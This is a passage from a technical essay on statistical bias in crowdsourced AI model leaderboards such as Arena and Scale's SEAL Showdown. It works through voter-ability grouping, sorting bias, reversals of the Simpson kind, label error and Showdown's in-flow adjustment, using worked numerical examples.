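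The votes fit the opposite conclusion equally well. If we reverse all the models' scores and replace every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$, the probabilities don't change, but Alder is far ahead and the beginners are wrong. An analyst has to choose between the two solutions by making an assumption, usually that most voters are reliable.

Grading voters against a ranking that they produced themselves is circular. Leaving out each person's own votes when grading that person removes the most obvious circularity, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the person shares with thousands of others. Arena's filter for anomalous voters, introduced in September 2025 to remove people who vote arbitrarily, may carry a milder form of the same risk. If the filter identifies these people by comparing their votes with everyone else's, it could also remove a few people who know something that most voters don't.

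A better approach would be to test voters on pairs with a known right answer, such as two programs of which only one works. That would be the closest thing to a GMAT score for judging answers. But most voters don't stay long enough to take a test of any length. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of participants in Showdown took part in three or fewer battles, and 95.3% took part in fewer than 20.

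Chatbot Arena's early records contained just as little data on each user. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from the research group that ran the site, contains around 53,000 votes from 19,000 network addresses, an average of fewer than three per address. A network address is also a poor way to identify a person. Colleagues in an office may share one, and someone who votes from a laptop at home and a phone on the train will appear as two people.

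An analyst can learn very little about a person's judgement from three votes. Suppose that half of all voters are good judges, who pick the right answer 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 60% of the time. After three test questions, the most accurate rule is to classify people as good judges only if they got all three right. This rule misclassifies 35% of voters, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 20 questions the error rate would still be 16%, and on Showdown only 4.7% of battles come from people who have taken part in at least 20 battles.

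### Judging the person by the prompt

Arena filters votes by prompt rather than by voter. In November 2025, when it was still called LMArena, it launched an Expert leaderboard that counts only votes on expert-level prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, an AI model, DeepSeek-v3-0324, classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it reflects the reasoning of an expert in the field. About 5.5% of prompts qualify.

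Since the labelling model never sees the answers, the competing models cannot influence the label. But which prompts get the label depends a good deal on the labeller and the definition. Arena's earlier label for hard prompts covers about a third of all prompts, but almost a third of the expert prompts don't qualify as hard. Most of these are advanced questions on non-technical subjects. The share of prompts that Arena classed as "instruction following" had earlier dropped sharply, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes the shift in categories largely to a change of labelling model.

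A more basic problem is that the label describes the task, although LMArena often writes about "expert users". One of its example expert prompts asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economics professor might ask that, but so might a student who has just learned of the theorem. A surgeon's vote on a lasagne recipe doesn't count toward the Expert leaderboard.

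Showdown's data give some idea of how often this kind of inference would be wrong, because Scale AI has its users' résumés. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that healthcare professionals sent 11% of all health questions on the platform, and only 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders, the topic where their share was highest. Legal professionals sent about a sixth of the requests for help with pleadings, motions and briefs. An analyst who assumed that doctors and lawyers sent these prompts would be wrong most of the time.

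### What the Expert leaderboard found

The Expert leaderboard does produce a different ranking. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores from 1 December 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, and xAI's Grok 4.1:

| Model | General leaderboard | Expert leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On the general leaderboard, Opus was five points behind Grok and would be expected to win about 49% of votes between the two. On expert prompts, it was 105 points ahead and would be expected to win about 65%.

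That change is too large to be noise, although the expert scores are less precise than they look. Opus 4.5 had joined the leaderboard only five days earlier, and LMArena's comparison gives no margins of error. As a rough guide, LMArena's *Text Arena* page listed 562 votes and a margin of ±26 points for the top expert model on the day the Expert leaderboard launched. If Opus and Grok had similar margins, the gap between them would be accurate to about ±37 points. The gap would still clearly favour Opus, but it could be anywhere from 70 to 140 points. Some of LMArena's smaller findings would fall within margins like these. For example, Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts without extended reasoning and 52 with it, a difference of only 33.

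LMArena attributes the wider gaps between models to experts' higher standards, but harder questions could explain them equally well. Two models may both answer easy questions well, giving voters little reason to prefer either, while a hard question shows which is better no matter who asks it.

Some of LMArena's own results point in this direction. Across 139 models, those with extended reasoning gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, and those without it lost 9. Extended reasoning is meant to help with difficult problems, and when Scale AI compared Claude models with and without it on Showdown, it helped on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones. Prompt difficulty could therefore explain this pattern without any difference between voters.

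LMArena also compared how far apart the top 30 models scored on different kinds of prompts, using the same number of votes for each kind. The scores spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. Because the samples were the same size, random error from a smaller dataset can't explain the wider range. But harder tasks would widen the range even if the same people voted, and so would fewer ties, since ties pull scores together.

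LMArena compared its Expert leaderboard with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which human professionals judge AI models' work on tasks from their own occupations. Five models allow a fair comparison, and the two rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs. However, LMArena ranks two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 and doesn't know which one GDPval used. If GDPval used the version without extended reasoning, the rankings agree on seven pairs. It is hard to conclude much from so few models.

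Both models in the December comparison have since fallen far. On Arena's general text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Opus 4.5 was 54th of 427 models and Grok 4.1 was 69th, so Opus is now ahead there as well. A change in the prompts may have contributed, since Arena found that battles inside direct chats, which it began to count in May, involve harder prompts and more coding. An analyst could investigate this using the history of all Arena's leaderboards by category, which Arena released in April 2026.

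Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, reports how often voters rejected both answers in battles between the top 25 models. On expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The recent rate across all prompts is about 9%. Gostev warns that requests and expectations have changed over the years, so the fall does not measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.

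The Expert leaderboard is probably more useful than the general one for a company that wants a model for difficult professional questions. The company is interested in the tasks, and it doesn't matter much whether the people who asked were experts. But the leaderboard is a poor substitute for an ability group, because both its tasks and its voters differ from those of the general leaderboard.

### Scale's comparison of professions

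Scale AI comes closer to measuring the person. Its Showdown voters are contributors to the company who use its chat application, and each may have only one account. An AI model assigns each user to one of 12 professional categories based on the latest job title on their résumé. This information exists before any vote and does not depend on the prompt. But people write their own résumés, and a job title doesn't measure how good someone is at the job, let alone at comparing two answers.

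Education levels can at least be ranked, but Scale's categories are loose. The technical report states that 88.6% of users have a college degree and 56.6% have an advanced or professional degree. But it defines the "College" group as people who are still enrolled, and its "Professional" group includes anyone with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Only 5.1% of users have a high-school education or less, so the lowest group would be small.

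Gu and colleagues tested whether profession affects votes, using 108,176 battle prompts from May 2024 to November 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the votes with and without information on profession and compared the fits with a likelihood ratio test. Even irrelevant information improves the fit a little. Profession added 209 parameters, the number it would take to give 20 AI models separate scores in 12 professions. If profession had no effect, the test statistic should be about 209, give or take 20. It was 392.62, or 304.65 after also controlling for the topic of the prompt.

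This is good evidence that profession matters, but the average effect seems to be small. The excess over 209, divided by twice the number of battles, gives the average improvement in log-likelihood per vote. If profession shifts the chance of a win from one half to $\tfrac12 + \delta$, the improvement is about $2\delta^2$. So

$$2\delta^2 \approx \frac{392.62 - 209}{2 \times 108{,}176} \approx 0.00085,$$

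and $\delta$ is about 0.02. In other words, profession typically shifts the chance of a win by around two percentage points, or 14 rating points. With the control for topic, the shift is about 1.5 percentage points. Larger differences for particular professions and models could still be hiding behind this average.

The test may also overstate the result's certainty. A standard likelihood ratio test treats every vote as independent, but one person's votes reflect that person's taste. On Showdown, a person's votes also tend to involve the same model, because every battle includes the user's in-flow model. If this dependence between votes inflated the test statistic by a quarter, the result with the control for topic would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

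The most striking difference between professions was in coding. Gu and colleagues split 32,535 coding battles into those judged by software engineers and those judged by everyone else. All four versions of Claude 4.5 in the comparison scored much higher with the engineers. This is better evidence about voters than the Expert leaderboard is, because both groups were judging answers to coding prompts. The effect of skill may be larger than this comparison shows, since "everyone else" includes people in data, IT and cybersecurity, many of whom presumably write code.

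The two groups may still have asked for different kinds of code. Gu and colleagues found that professionals ask harder questions within their own fields. Of medical professionals' questions about medicine, 61.2% were highly difficult, meaning that answering them would take an advanced degree, as were 50.7% of legal professionals' questions about law. The gap between professionals and others was smaller in software. Professionals also ask about different things within a topic. Healthcare workers ask more about surgery and patient records, while other people ask more about sleep, exercise and skin problems.

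Controlling for topic therefore doesn't make the tasks equal, and the remaining differences can be large. Suppose that, whoever is judging, one model beats another in 70% of votes on difficult medical questions and 50% of votes on easier ones. If 61% of doctors' questions are difficult, the first model wins 62% of their votes and leads by 87 points. If only 20% of other people's questions are difficult, it wins 54% of their votes and leads by 28 points. Doctors seem to like the model much more, even though a doctor and a plumber with the same question would be equally likely to vote for it.

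Scale AI has a commercial interest in these findings. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes the company as a data-labelling startup and Showdown as a ranking system for different regions, professions and age groups. Evidence that professions differ helps promote such a ranking, and Gu and colleagues end by calling for evaluation and training that take profession into account. Scale has also promised not to share the votes behind its rankings with outsiders, which protects the leaderboard from manipulation but prevents independent researchers from checking the analysis. Arena also has an interest in showing that its votes contain expert judgement, and it carries out private evaluations.

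### Different preferences are not sorting bias

The results from Arena and Scale show that different groups of votes favour different models, but not that sorting has distorted the combined ranking.

Groups can disagree even when an organiser controls who takes part and what they see. In 2025, Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, recruited people from set demographic groups in the United States and Britain for its HUMAINE leaderboard. The participants did not choose which models to compare, but their preferences still differed, particularly by age. This design can make the voters resemble a target population, but age and nationality do not measure ability.

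Sorting bias is more plausible on Showdown than on HUMAINE, because Showdown's users select one of the two models to be compared in each battle, and engineers may select different models from other people. Scale could check for this bias by counting how often users in each profession compared each pair of models. Gu and colleagues report which models each profession preferred, but not which ones it compared.

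## Ranking within ability groups and combining the results

If engineers and other users have used different models, the usual remedy is to compare models only within groups of similar users, then combine the groups' results in fixed proportions. Statisticians call these steps stratification and standardisation. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but it requires accurate ability labels and far more votes than an ordinary ranking.

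### The procedure

1. Choose the target population, such as "half experts and half novices" or "the mix of everyone who voted last month".
2. Divide users into ability groups, using only information from before the battle.
3. Check that each group's battles connect all the models.
4. Fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores in each group.
5. Turn the scores into predicted win rates, and average these using the target population's proportions as weights.

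The last step is

$$\bar P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_g w_g\,\sigma(\theta_A^g - \theta_B^g),$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the target population, $\theta_A^g$ is model A's score in that group, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from before. The result is the share of votes that A should win if the target population were to judge it against B. To get a single list, the analyst can add up each model's expected shares against all the others, as in a round-robin tournament, or fit one new score per model to the combined shares.

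The second step is to exclude any variable that the models may have influenced. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods, traces the principle to the statistician Edward Simpson, who pointed out that an analyst can adjust for causes but not for effects. An analyst can therefore group users by job title but not by the number of follow-up questions they ask, because a poor answer may lead to more questions, and grouping by their number would hide part of the difference between the models.

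The third step is easy to overlook because software will produce a ranking even if the models aren't all connected. Two models are connected if a chain of battles links them. Without a chain, the votes contain no information about the gap between them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* fits separate rankings to 388 groups of Arena votes, defined by language, task or both. In the group for creative writing in Italian, a Llama 4 model had beaten a GPT-4.1 model, and o3 had beaten an experimental Nova model, but nobody had compared either of the first two with either of the last two. The fit still ranked all four. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, which can't connect all 52 models in the data because that takes at least 51 pairs.

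Scores within a group are finite only if a chain of wins leads from each model to every other, with a tie counting as half a win in each direction. A chain of battles is not enough, because a model that won all its battles in the group would have an infinite best-fitting score.

Small groups can also look more unanimous than they are. The same paper reports that scores spread out much further within language groups than in the overall ranking, and treats this as a sign that people who share a language agree. But it tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. If 50 votes were decided by coin toss and the pairs of models compared formed no loops, some set of scores would fit all 50 almost perfectly. Scores spread out less within randomly formed groups, but this supports the paper's interpretation only if those groups were as small as the language groups.

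### When the method works

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, prove that pooled choices reflect a population's average preferences if either the options people see don't depend on who they are or everyone has the same preferences. If neither is true, the preferences inferred from the data can be almost anything.

They illustrate this with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Three quarters of the cat people choose only between a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people are also offered a fish. In the pooled data, people choose the dog 50% of the time without a fish and 70% of the time with one. Offering a fish seems to make dogs more attractive, although the true average is 62.5%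 in both cases.

The same result applies within an ability group. Either the choice of which models to compare must be unrelated to the users' tastes and prompts, or everyone in the group must have the same tastes. The second condition is implausible for a group as broad as "software engineers", so the analysis usually depends on the first. Suppose that engineers who work on databases mostly see comparisons involving Alder, and engineers who design web pages mostly see comparisons involving Birch. The analysis treats these engineers as interchangeable because they have the same ability label. If database questions are harder for Alder's opponents, Alder's rating will be too high.

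An analyst cannot tell from the votes alone whether this condition holds. Tomlinson and colleagues consider it more reasonable to assume when an algorithm picks the options and the analyst knows what information the algorithm used. When people find the options by browsing, basic facts about a person, such as age, are unlikely to explain which options that person saw.

Every group must also supply comparisons. If no novices evaluated B, the analyst can't tell from the data how novices would judge it. Fitting scores relaxes this requirement because novices only need to have compared B with a model that connects it to the others, but the analyst has to assume that one score per model is enough within each group.

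### A lead that reverses

Suppose that models A and B never face each other, but each has 1,000 battles against C. Experts prefer A to C 60% of the time and B to C 65%. Novices prefer A to C 80% of the time and B to C 85%. B is therefore better than A for both groups. But 90% of the voters in A's battles are novices, and 90% of those in B's are experts.

| | Wins among experts | Wins among novices | All wins |
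|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 60 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 780 of 1,000 |
| B against C | 585 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 670 of 1,000 |

In the pooled votes, A wins 78% of its battles and B wins 67%, so A leads by about 97 Arena points. But B leads by 37 points among experts and about 60 among novices.

Half of the 2,000 voters are experts. If the target population has the same mix, A would win 70% of votes against C and B would win 75%, which puts B 44 points ahead of A. B leads with any mix of the two groups, so the exact weights don't matter much here. The weights would decide the winner if experts and novices preferred different models.

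Weighting the votes gives the same answer. Only 100 of A's voters are experts, and they need to represent 500, so each of their votes counts five times. Each of the 900 novice votes counts as five ninths of a vote. A then has 300 weighted wins from experts and 400 from novices, which is 70% of 1,000. Arena's current weights don't make this adjustment, since they don't depend on who is judging.

Reversals of this kind also happen in real data. *Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2025) discusses a survey of women in Newcastle in the early 1970s. Twenty years later, 24% of the smokers had died, compared with 31% of the non-smokers, but the non-smokers were much older when surveyed. Among women under 65, 18% of smokers and 12% of non-smokers had died, and among older women the rates were almost equal. If both groups had the same age mix as the whole sample, 31% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers would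 have died.

### What wrong labels do

Unlike age, ability isn't easy to record. Suppose that a random 20% of users in the example have the wrong label. The users labeled as experts who judged A now consist of 80 real experts and 180 novices, because so many novices judged A. Most of the users labeled as experts who judged B really are experts.

| | Labelled experts | Labelled novices |
|---|---|---|
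| A's win rate against C | 73.8% | 79.5% |
| B's win rate against C | 65.5% | 71.2% |

A leads in both groups again. Weighting the two groups equally puts A 73 points ahead, down from 97 before the adjustment, when A should be 44 points behind. An analyst who saw A ahead in the pooled data, among "experts" and among "novices" would probably stop worrying about sorting.

If mistakes in grouping are random, the adjusted result should usually lie between the unadjusted figure and the correct one, according to *Differential misclassification of confounders in comparative evaluation of hospital care quality*, a study of caesarean rates in Italy. If the mistakes are not random, the error can go in either direction. Mistakes could be non-random if an AI model labelled users by reading whole conversations and took a sophisticated answer as a sign of a sophisticated user.

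With sorting this strong, the adjustment ranks B ahead of A only if fewer than about 4% of the labels are wrong. The 20-question test of judgement described earlier would get 16% wrong. When sorting is weaker, more of the labels can be wrong. If experts made up 30% of A's voters and 70% of B's, A would still lead in the pooled votes, by 74% to 71%, but the adjustment would restore the right order with up to about 18% of labels wrong.

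An analyst who knows the error rate can do better. Among A's voters, let $x$ be the number of wins from real experts and $y$ the number from real novices. With 20% of labels wrong, the labelled groups should contain

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 192 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2x + 0.8y = 588$$

wins, and solving these equations recovers the true values of 60 and 720. The same calculation recovers the number of battles in each group. However, it amplifies the random error in the votes, and it fails if the error rate differs between A's voters and B's. Someone would also have to measure the error rate by testing a sample of users properly.

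### Why scores do not average

The procedure combines win rates instead of scores because the two give different answers, even without any sorting. Suppose equal numbers of experts and novices compare A directly with B, and experts prefer A 90% of the time and novices 60%. A wins 75% of all votes, which is a lead of 191 points. But A leads by 382 points among experts and 70 among novices, an average of 226.

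A lead of 226 points would mean winning 79% of votes, but A wins only 75%. The two differ because the same change in win rate is worth more points the further the win rate is from 50%. Going from 75% to 90% adds 191 points, while going from 75% to 60% subtracts only 120. The group with the more lopsided vote therefore affects the average score more than the average win rate.

No choice of weights solves this in general. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) derives weights that correctly average group results expressed as differences or ratios of probabilities, but shows that no such general weights exist for odds ratios. A gap in Arena points is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so it has the same problem.

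Pooling the two groups can change the score gap between two models even when the gap is the same in both groups. Suppose model A wins 20% of its battles against model C among experts and 80% among novices, and model B scores 100 points higher than A in both groups. B then beats C in 31% of battles among experts and 88% among novices. If equal numbers of experts and novices judge each model, A wins 50% overall and B wins 59%, so B's pooled lead is only 65 points.

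B's lead grew from 65 points to 100 after the votes were split even though this example has no sorting, so the growth is not evidence that sorting had been reducing B's lead. Kenah complains that epidemiologists often treat a change in the estimate as the definition of confounding (their term for the general problem that includes sorting bias), when it is only a rough diagnostic. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Rothman diagrams* (2023), adds that this effect of the scale can shrink a gap but never reverse it, and that real differences between groups are a much more common source of false alarms.

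Comparing win rates avoids the false alarm. If the target population has the same mix as the voters in every pairing, the combined win rates equal the pooled ones, as they do in both of these examples. In the earlier reversal, A's win rate fell from 78% to 70% because its voters differed from the overall mix.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard averages scores across groups before calculating win rates. The leaderboard gives each model an overall score plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and averages the adjustments using census proportions. When groups differ only a little, this gives much the same result as averaging win rates. For example, if one group prefers A by 60 to 40 and the other is evenly split, both methods give A a lead of 35 points. The choice could matter more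 for a model that divides people, such as the Mistral model that ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

### How many votes it takes

When two models are close to even, $n$ decisive votes between them give the gap a standard error of about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points. A standard error of 5 points, or a margin of about ±10, takes some 4,800 votes in each ability group. If only 68% of votes are decisive, as in Caoui's data, that means 7,100 battles. A lopsided contest needs more, about 13,400 votes if one model wins 90% of the time. If the two models meet only through a third that is about equally good, each of them needs about 9,700 votes against it.

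A full leaderboard needs fewer votes per pair than comparing each pair separately, because every battle helps to place several models. If $M$ models of similar strength are paired equally often, estimating the rating gap between any two of them with a standard error of 5 points takes about $4{,}800 \times (M-1)$ votes per group. For 20 models, that is around 92,000 votes.

Sorting makes the adjusted result even less precise. With 1,000 battles per model, the pooled result in the reversal example wrongly shows A ahead by 97 points, give or take 35, which looks conclusive. The adjusted result correctly shows B ahead by 44 points, but the margin of error is 54 because half of the weight now falls on cells with only 100 votes. Ten times as many battles would reduce that margin to 17 points. Adjustment therefore loses the most precision when sorting is strong, which is also when it is most needed.

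In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour, and a typical comparison took 15 minutes, so it cost £2.25. Reducing the standard error of a typical gap between two of their 28 models to 5 points would take about 130,000 comparisons per group, at a cost of almost £300,000. They collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 demographic groups, so fitting each group separately would have given a standard error of around 40 points.

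Partial pooling pulls each group's scores towards the overall scores, especially where the group has little data. This makes small groups usable, but it also makes the groups look more alike than they are. With ability groups, that would tend to hide the differences the analyst is looking for.

### What random pairing already secures

Arena draws each pair of models independently of the user's identity (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026, *Pluralistic Leaderboards*). This meets the first condition of Tomlinson and colleagues without any ability labels. Chance can still give A more expert voters than B, but the effect is small. Among 1,000 voters from a population that is half experts, the share of experts typically varies by 1.6 percentage points, which would move A's result against C by less than 3 Arena points.

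Changes in the audience over time can cause larger errors. Suppose that A faced C when experts made up 30% of voters, and B faced C later, when experts made up 50%. A would have won 74% of its battles and B 75%, a gap of 9 rating points. If the later voters had judged both models, the gap would have been 44 points. The analyst can correct for this without knowing anyone's ability by comparing A and B only on votes from the same weeks, provided that both models were available for battles then.

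Random pairing also doesn't make the voters resemble the target population. A hospital choosing a model for its doctors may not care what Arena's visitors prefer on average. Ability groups are useful even without sorting, because the hospital can give the relevant group all the weight.

Wrong labels also do less harm for this purpose. If equal numbers of experts and novices judge both models and 20% of the labels are wrong, voters labelled as experts prefer A to C 64% of the time and B to C 69%. B then leads A by 39 points, close to the true lead of 37. Mislabelling reversed the order earlier only because it affected A's voters and B's voters so differently.

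### Conditioning on the prompt instead

Arenas have the prompt for every battle, so an analyst could group battles by prompt and ignore the user, but this again takes many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each category needs 3,000 to 5,000. So few people ask about SQL, a database language, that an arena would have to collect about a million votes in total to produce a leaderboard for it.

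Their alternative is to train a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every model on the leaderboard. In the notation used here, it replaces $\theta_A$ with a function $\theta_A(x)$ of the prompt $x$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma(\theta_A(x) - \theta_B(x))$$

The system trains on ordinary arena votes and learns which prompts resemble each other, so it can rank models for a prompt that nobody has asked before. To produce a leaderboard for a set of prompts, Frick and colleagues average the predicted win rates over those prompts and fit new scores to the result. They don't average the scores directly, for the reason given above.

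In January 2025, a router that used the predictions to choose a model for each prompt reached first place on Chatbot Arena. This is good evidence that models have different strengths and that prompts can be used to tell which strengths matter, at least for the people who vote there.

Prompts reveal much less about who is voting. If experts and novices ask the same question and disagree about the answers, the system predicts the average of their votes. If both groups in the reversal example asked the same questions, conditioning on the prompt would change nothing, and A would still lead by 97 points. The method would correct the ranking only to the extent that the two groups' prompts differed.

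### Rankings for voters who disagree

Combining the groups into one ranking may serve some people badly, even if the groups are weighted correctly. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models. In one population, 60% of users rank them *a, b, c, d, e, f*, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. A second population has much more varied tastes, but every pairwise comparison has the same result as in the first. Bradley–Terry therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top. Everyone in the second population has their favourite model among those three, but 40% of users in the first like those three least.

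No analysis of the pooled win rates can tell these populations apart. Ranking within ability groups would reveal the difference if the split followed ability. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels, adapted from the theory of committee elections. A top-$k$ list is locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to every model on the list. The list *a, b, c* fails because 40% of users prefer *f* to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third, while *a, b, f* passes. A ranking is locally stable if its top-$k$ list is locally stable for every $k$.

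Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by simulating a population from Arena's 2025 votes. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category as a cluster of users with similar rankings. When users stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and the top five models. With more variation within clusters, it broke the rule only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never did. The new methods followed the rule in every case. But the users were simulated, and real people do not each belong to one prompt category.

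The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. The algorithm provably keeps the share of dissatisfied users below roughly $16/k$, where $k$ is the number of models in the list. For lists of up to 16 models, that limit is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Turning the lists into a full ranking weakens the guarantee by at least a factor of four.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes publishing several rankings. It counts a vote as covered if at least one ranking predicted it with enough confidence, and finds that five rankings together cover more than 96% of Arena votes, against 21% for the global ranking. This measure is generous, because any ranking with widely spaced scores would cover every vote if it were published alongside its exact reverse. Readers would also have to know which of the five rankings to follow. The data don't identify voters,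 so nobody can check whether one person's votes consistently fit the same ranking.

Local stability produces a single list, but to use it an arena would have to change how it collects votes. The algorithm chooses each pair based on the user's earlier answers, so it can't use existing data, and it assumes that a user's preferences stay the same across prompts. Finding out whether someone prefers a model outside the top ten to every model in it takes at least ten votes from that person, more than most people cast on Showdown.

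## Adjusting when users pick a model or decline to vote

Random pairing stops users' tastes from deciding which models they judge. Showdown gives up part of that protection to collect votes during people's ordinary work. Each battle compares the model the user was already chatting with to another model, and the user can decline to take part. Scale AI tries to correct for the resulting bias with an extra term in its ranking model, but that term can also remove real preferences.

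### How Showdown sets up a battle

Showdown's voters can switch models in Scale AI's chat application whenever they like. They can also opt out of battles altogether, according to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025). They aren't paid, but Bloomberg reports that they are attracted by free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month.

Occasionally, the application offers a battle, which the user can skip before any answers appear. If the user accepts, the application shows two unnamed answers side by side, one from the in-flow model and one from an opponent. The user picks one of them, or votes "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winning answer, or from the in-flow model's answer after a tie. It also encourages the user to switch to the winner, so each vote can change which model is in flow at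 the next battle.

Scale AI didn't want the most popular models to dominate the data, and in September 2025 GPT-4.1 had far more traffic than any other. It therefore chooses battles in two steps. It first draws a pool of model pairs, giving pair $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_a}{N_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{V_a}{N_a+1}},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of battles the pair has had and $V_a$ is the estimated variance of its results. This is the amount by which one more battle would reduce the standard error of the pair's win rate. If the variances are equal, a pair with 100 battles is about 31 times as likely to enter the pool as a pair with 1,000.

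The system then looks for people who are chatting with one of the two models and offers them the battle. A pair has to wait if nobody is using either model. Scale AI acknowledges that this second step makes the final probabilities differ from the intended ones, but reports that battles were still spread more evenly across models than traffic was.

Uneven numbers of battles are the easier problem, because weights like Arena's can correct for them. The mix of voters can be skewed even when the numbers are equal. Suppose Showdown needs 1,000 battles between A and B, and nine times as many people are chatting with A as with B. If the system offers the battle to whoever is available, about 900 of the votes will come from people who had chosen A.

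Showdown was still ranking new models in spring 2026. At that time, Scale Labs, the company's research arm, listed between 5,400 and 55,200 votes for each of the top five. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* refers readers to the technical report for details.

### What the in-flow term removes

Scale AI's ranking model includes an intercept, which can absorb an advantage for one side of the screen, and a term for the in-flow model. Leaving out the intercept, we can write it as

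$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \delta f,$$

where $f$ is $+1$ if A is in flow and $-1$ if B is. The report says that the term should capture "any effects from a model being part of the ongoing conversation", but gives no estimate of $\delta$.

Such effects are plausible because the in-flow model continues from its own earlier answers, while the opponent takes over a conversation that another model began. The user may also recognise the in-flow model's style. However, people also tend to choose models they like, and $\delta$ will also reflect that preference.

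Suppose that everyone on a site uses either A or B, and that the votes look like this:

| In-flow model | Share of users | A's share of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 20% |

Overall, A wins 62% of the votes, a lead of about 85 points. With the in-flow term, the model has to satisfy two equations:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \delta = \ln 4, \qquad \theta_A - \theta_B - \delta = -\ln 4.$$

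The only solution is $\theta_A = \theta_B$ and $\delta = \ln 4$, or 241 points. The leaderboard would show a tie and a large in-flow advantage.

The 70–30 split doesn't appear in these equations, so A would still tie with B if 99% of users had chosen B. The adjusted scores depend on how often each model's own users prefer it, not on how many users it has. This can reverse a ranking. If B's users preferred it only 75% of the time, A would lead by 25 points after the adjustment, whatever the size of the two groups. With 70% of users on B, B would win 58.5% of all votes and still rank second.

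Whether the 85-point lead or the tie is correct depends on why people favour the model they are using. If they chose it because it suits them, and would prefer it just as often in a fresh conversation, the lead is correct. A company choosing one model for all these people should then pick A, but the in-flow term removes the lead that supports that choice.

The tie is correct if people have no real preference and the whole advantage comes from the ongoing conversation. For example, 70% of them may be using A only because an employer made it the default. If the employer had made B the default, they would be voting for B.

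The 241 points may also come partly from taste and partly from the conversation. If each accounts for half, each group would prefer its own model by two to one in a fair comparison. A would then win about 57% of votes and lead by 47 points.

All three explanations produce the same votes. Tomlinson and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about the people choosing, it is impossible to tell whether the available options changed what people wanted or whether people with different tastes saw different options. Arena's correction for battles inside direct chats has the same ambiguity, because people who chat with one company's model may simply like that company's models.

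Scale AI has checked whether the in-flow setting explained why GPT-5 ranked very low when it joined in late 2025. A newly added model has no users of its own, so at first it always appears as the opponent, and any in-flow advantage works against it. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5, the company then asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 lost clearly to nine of its 12 opponents and was roughly level with the other three, so the in-flow setting probably didn't cause its low rank. But the post doesn't compare these win rates with those from ordinary battles, so it gives no estimate of the in-flow effect.

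### How nudges create sorting

Sorting can develop even if people start with a random model. Suppose that 70% of people are fans of A and 30% are fans of B, and that fans vote for their favourite 80% of the time. Being in flow gives a model no advantage. Everyone starts with A or B at random, judges one battle between them, and follows the nudge to the winner. Afterwards, 80% of each group is using its favourite model, and the next round of battles looks like this:

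| In-flow model | Share of battles | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 74% |
| B | 38% | 42% |

A still wins 62% of all votes, so its true lead is still 85 points. But because people followed the site's advice, A does much better when it is in flow. The ranking model therefore estimates an in-flow advantage of 119 points, although none exists, and this term lowers its estimate of A's lead to 64 points, a quarter below the true lead.

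### Weighting and regression

The same tastes can influence both which options people see and which one they choose. Tomlinson and colleagues call this general problem "choice set confounding" and adapt two standard remedies from causal inference.

One remedy is to weight each vote by how unusual the options were for that kind of person. If $x$ stands for a person's recorded traits, $C$ for the choice set, and $m$ for the number of different choice sets in the data, the weight is

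$$w = \frac{1}{m\,P(C \mid x)}.$$

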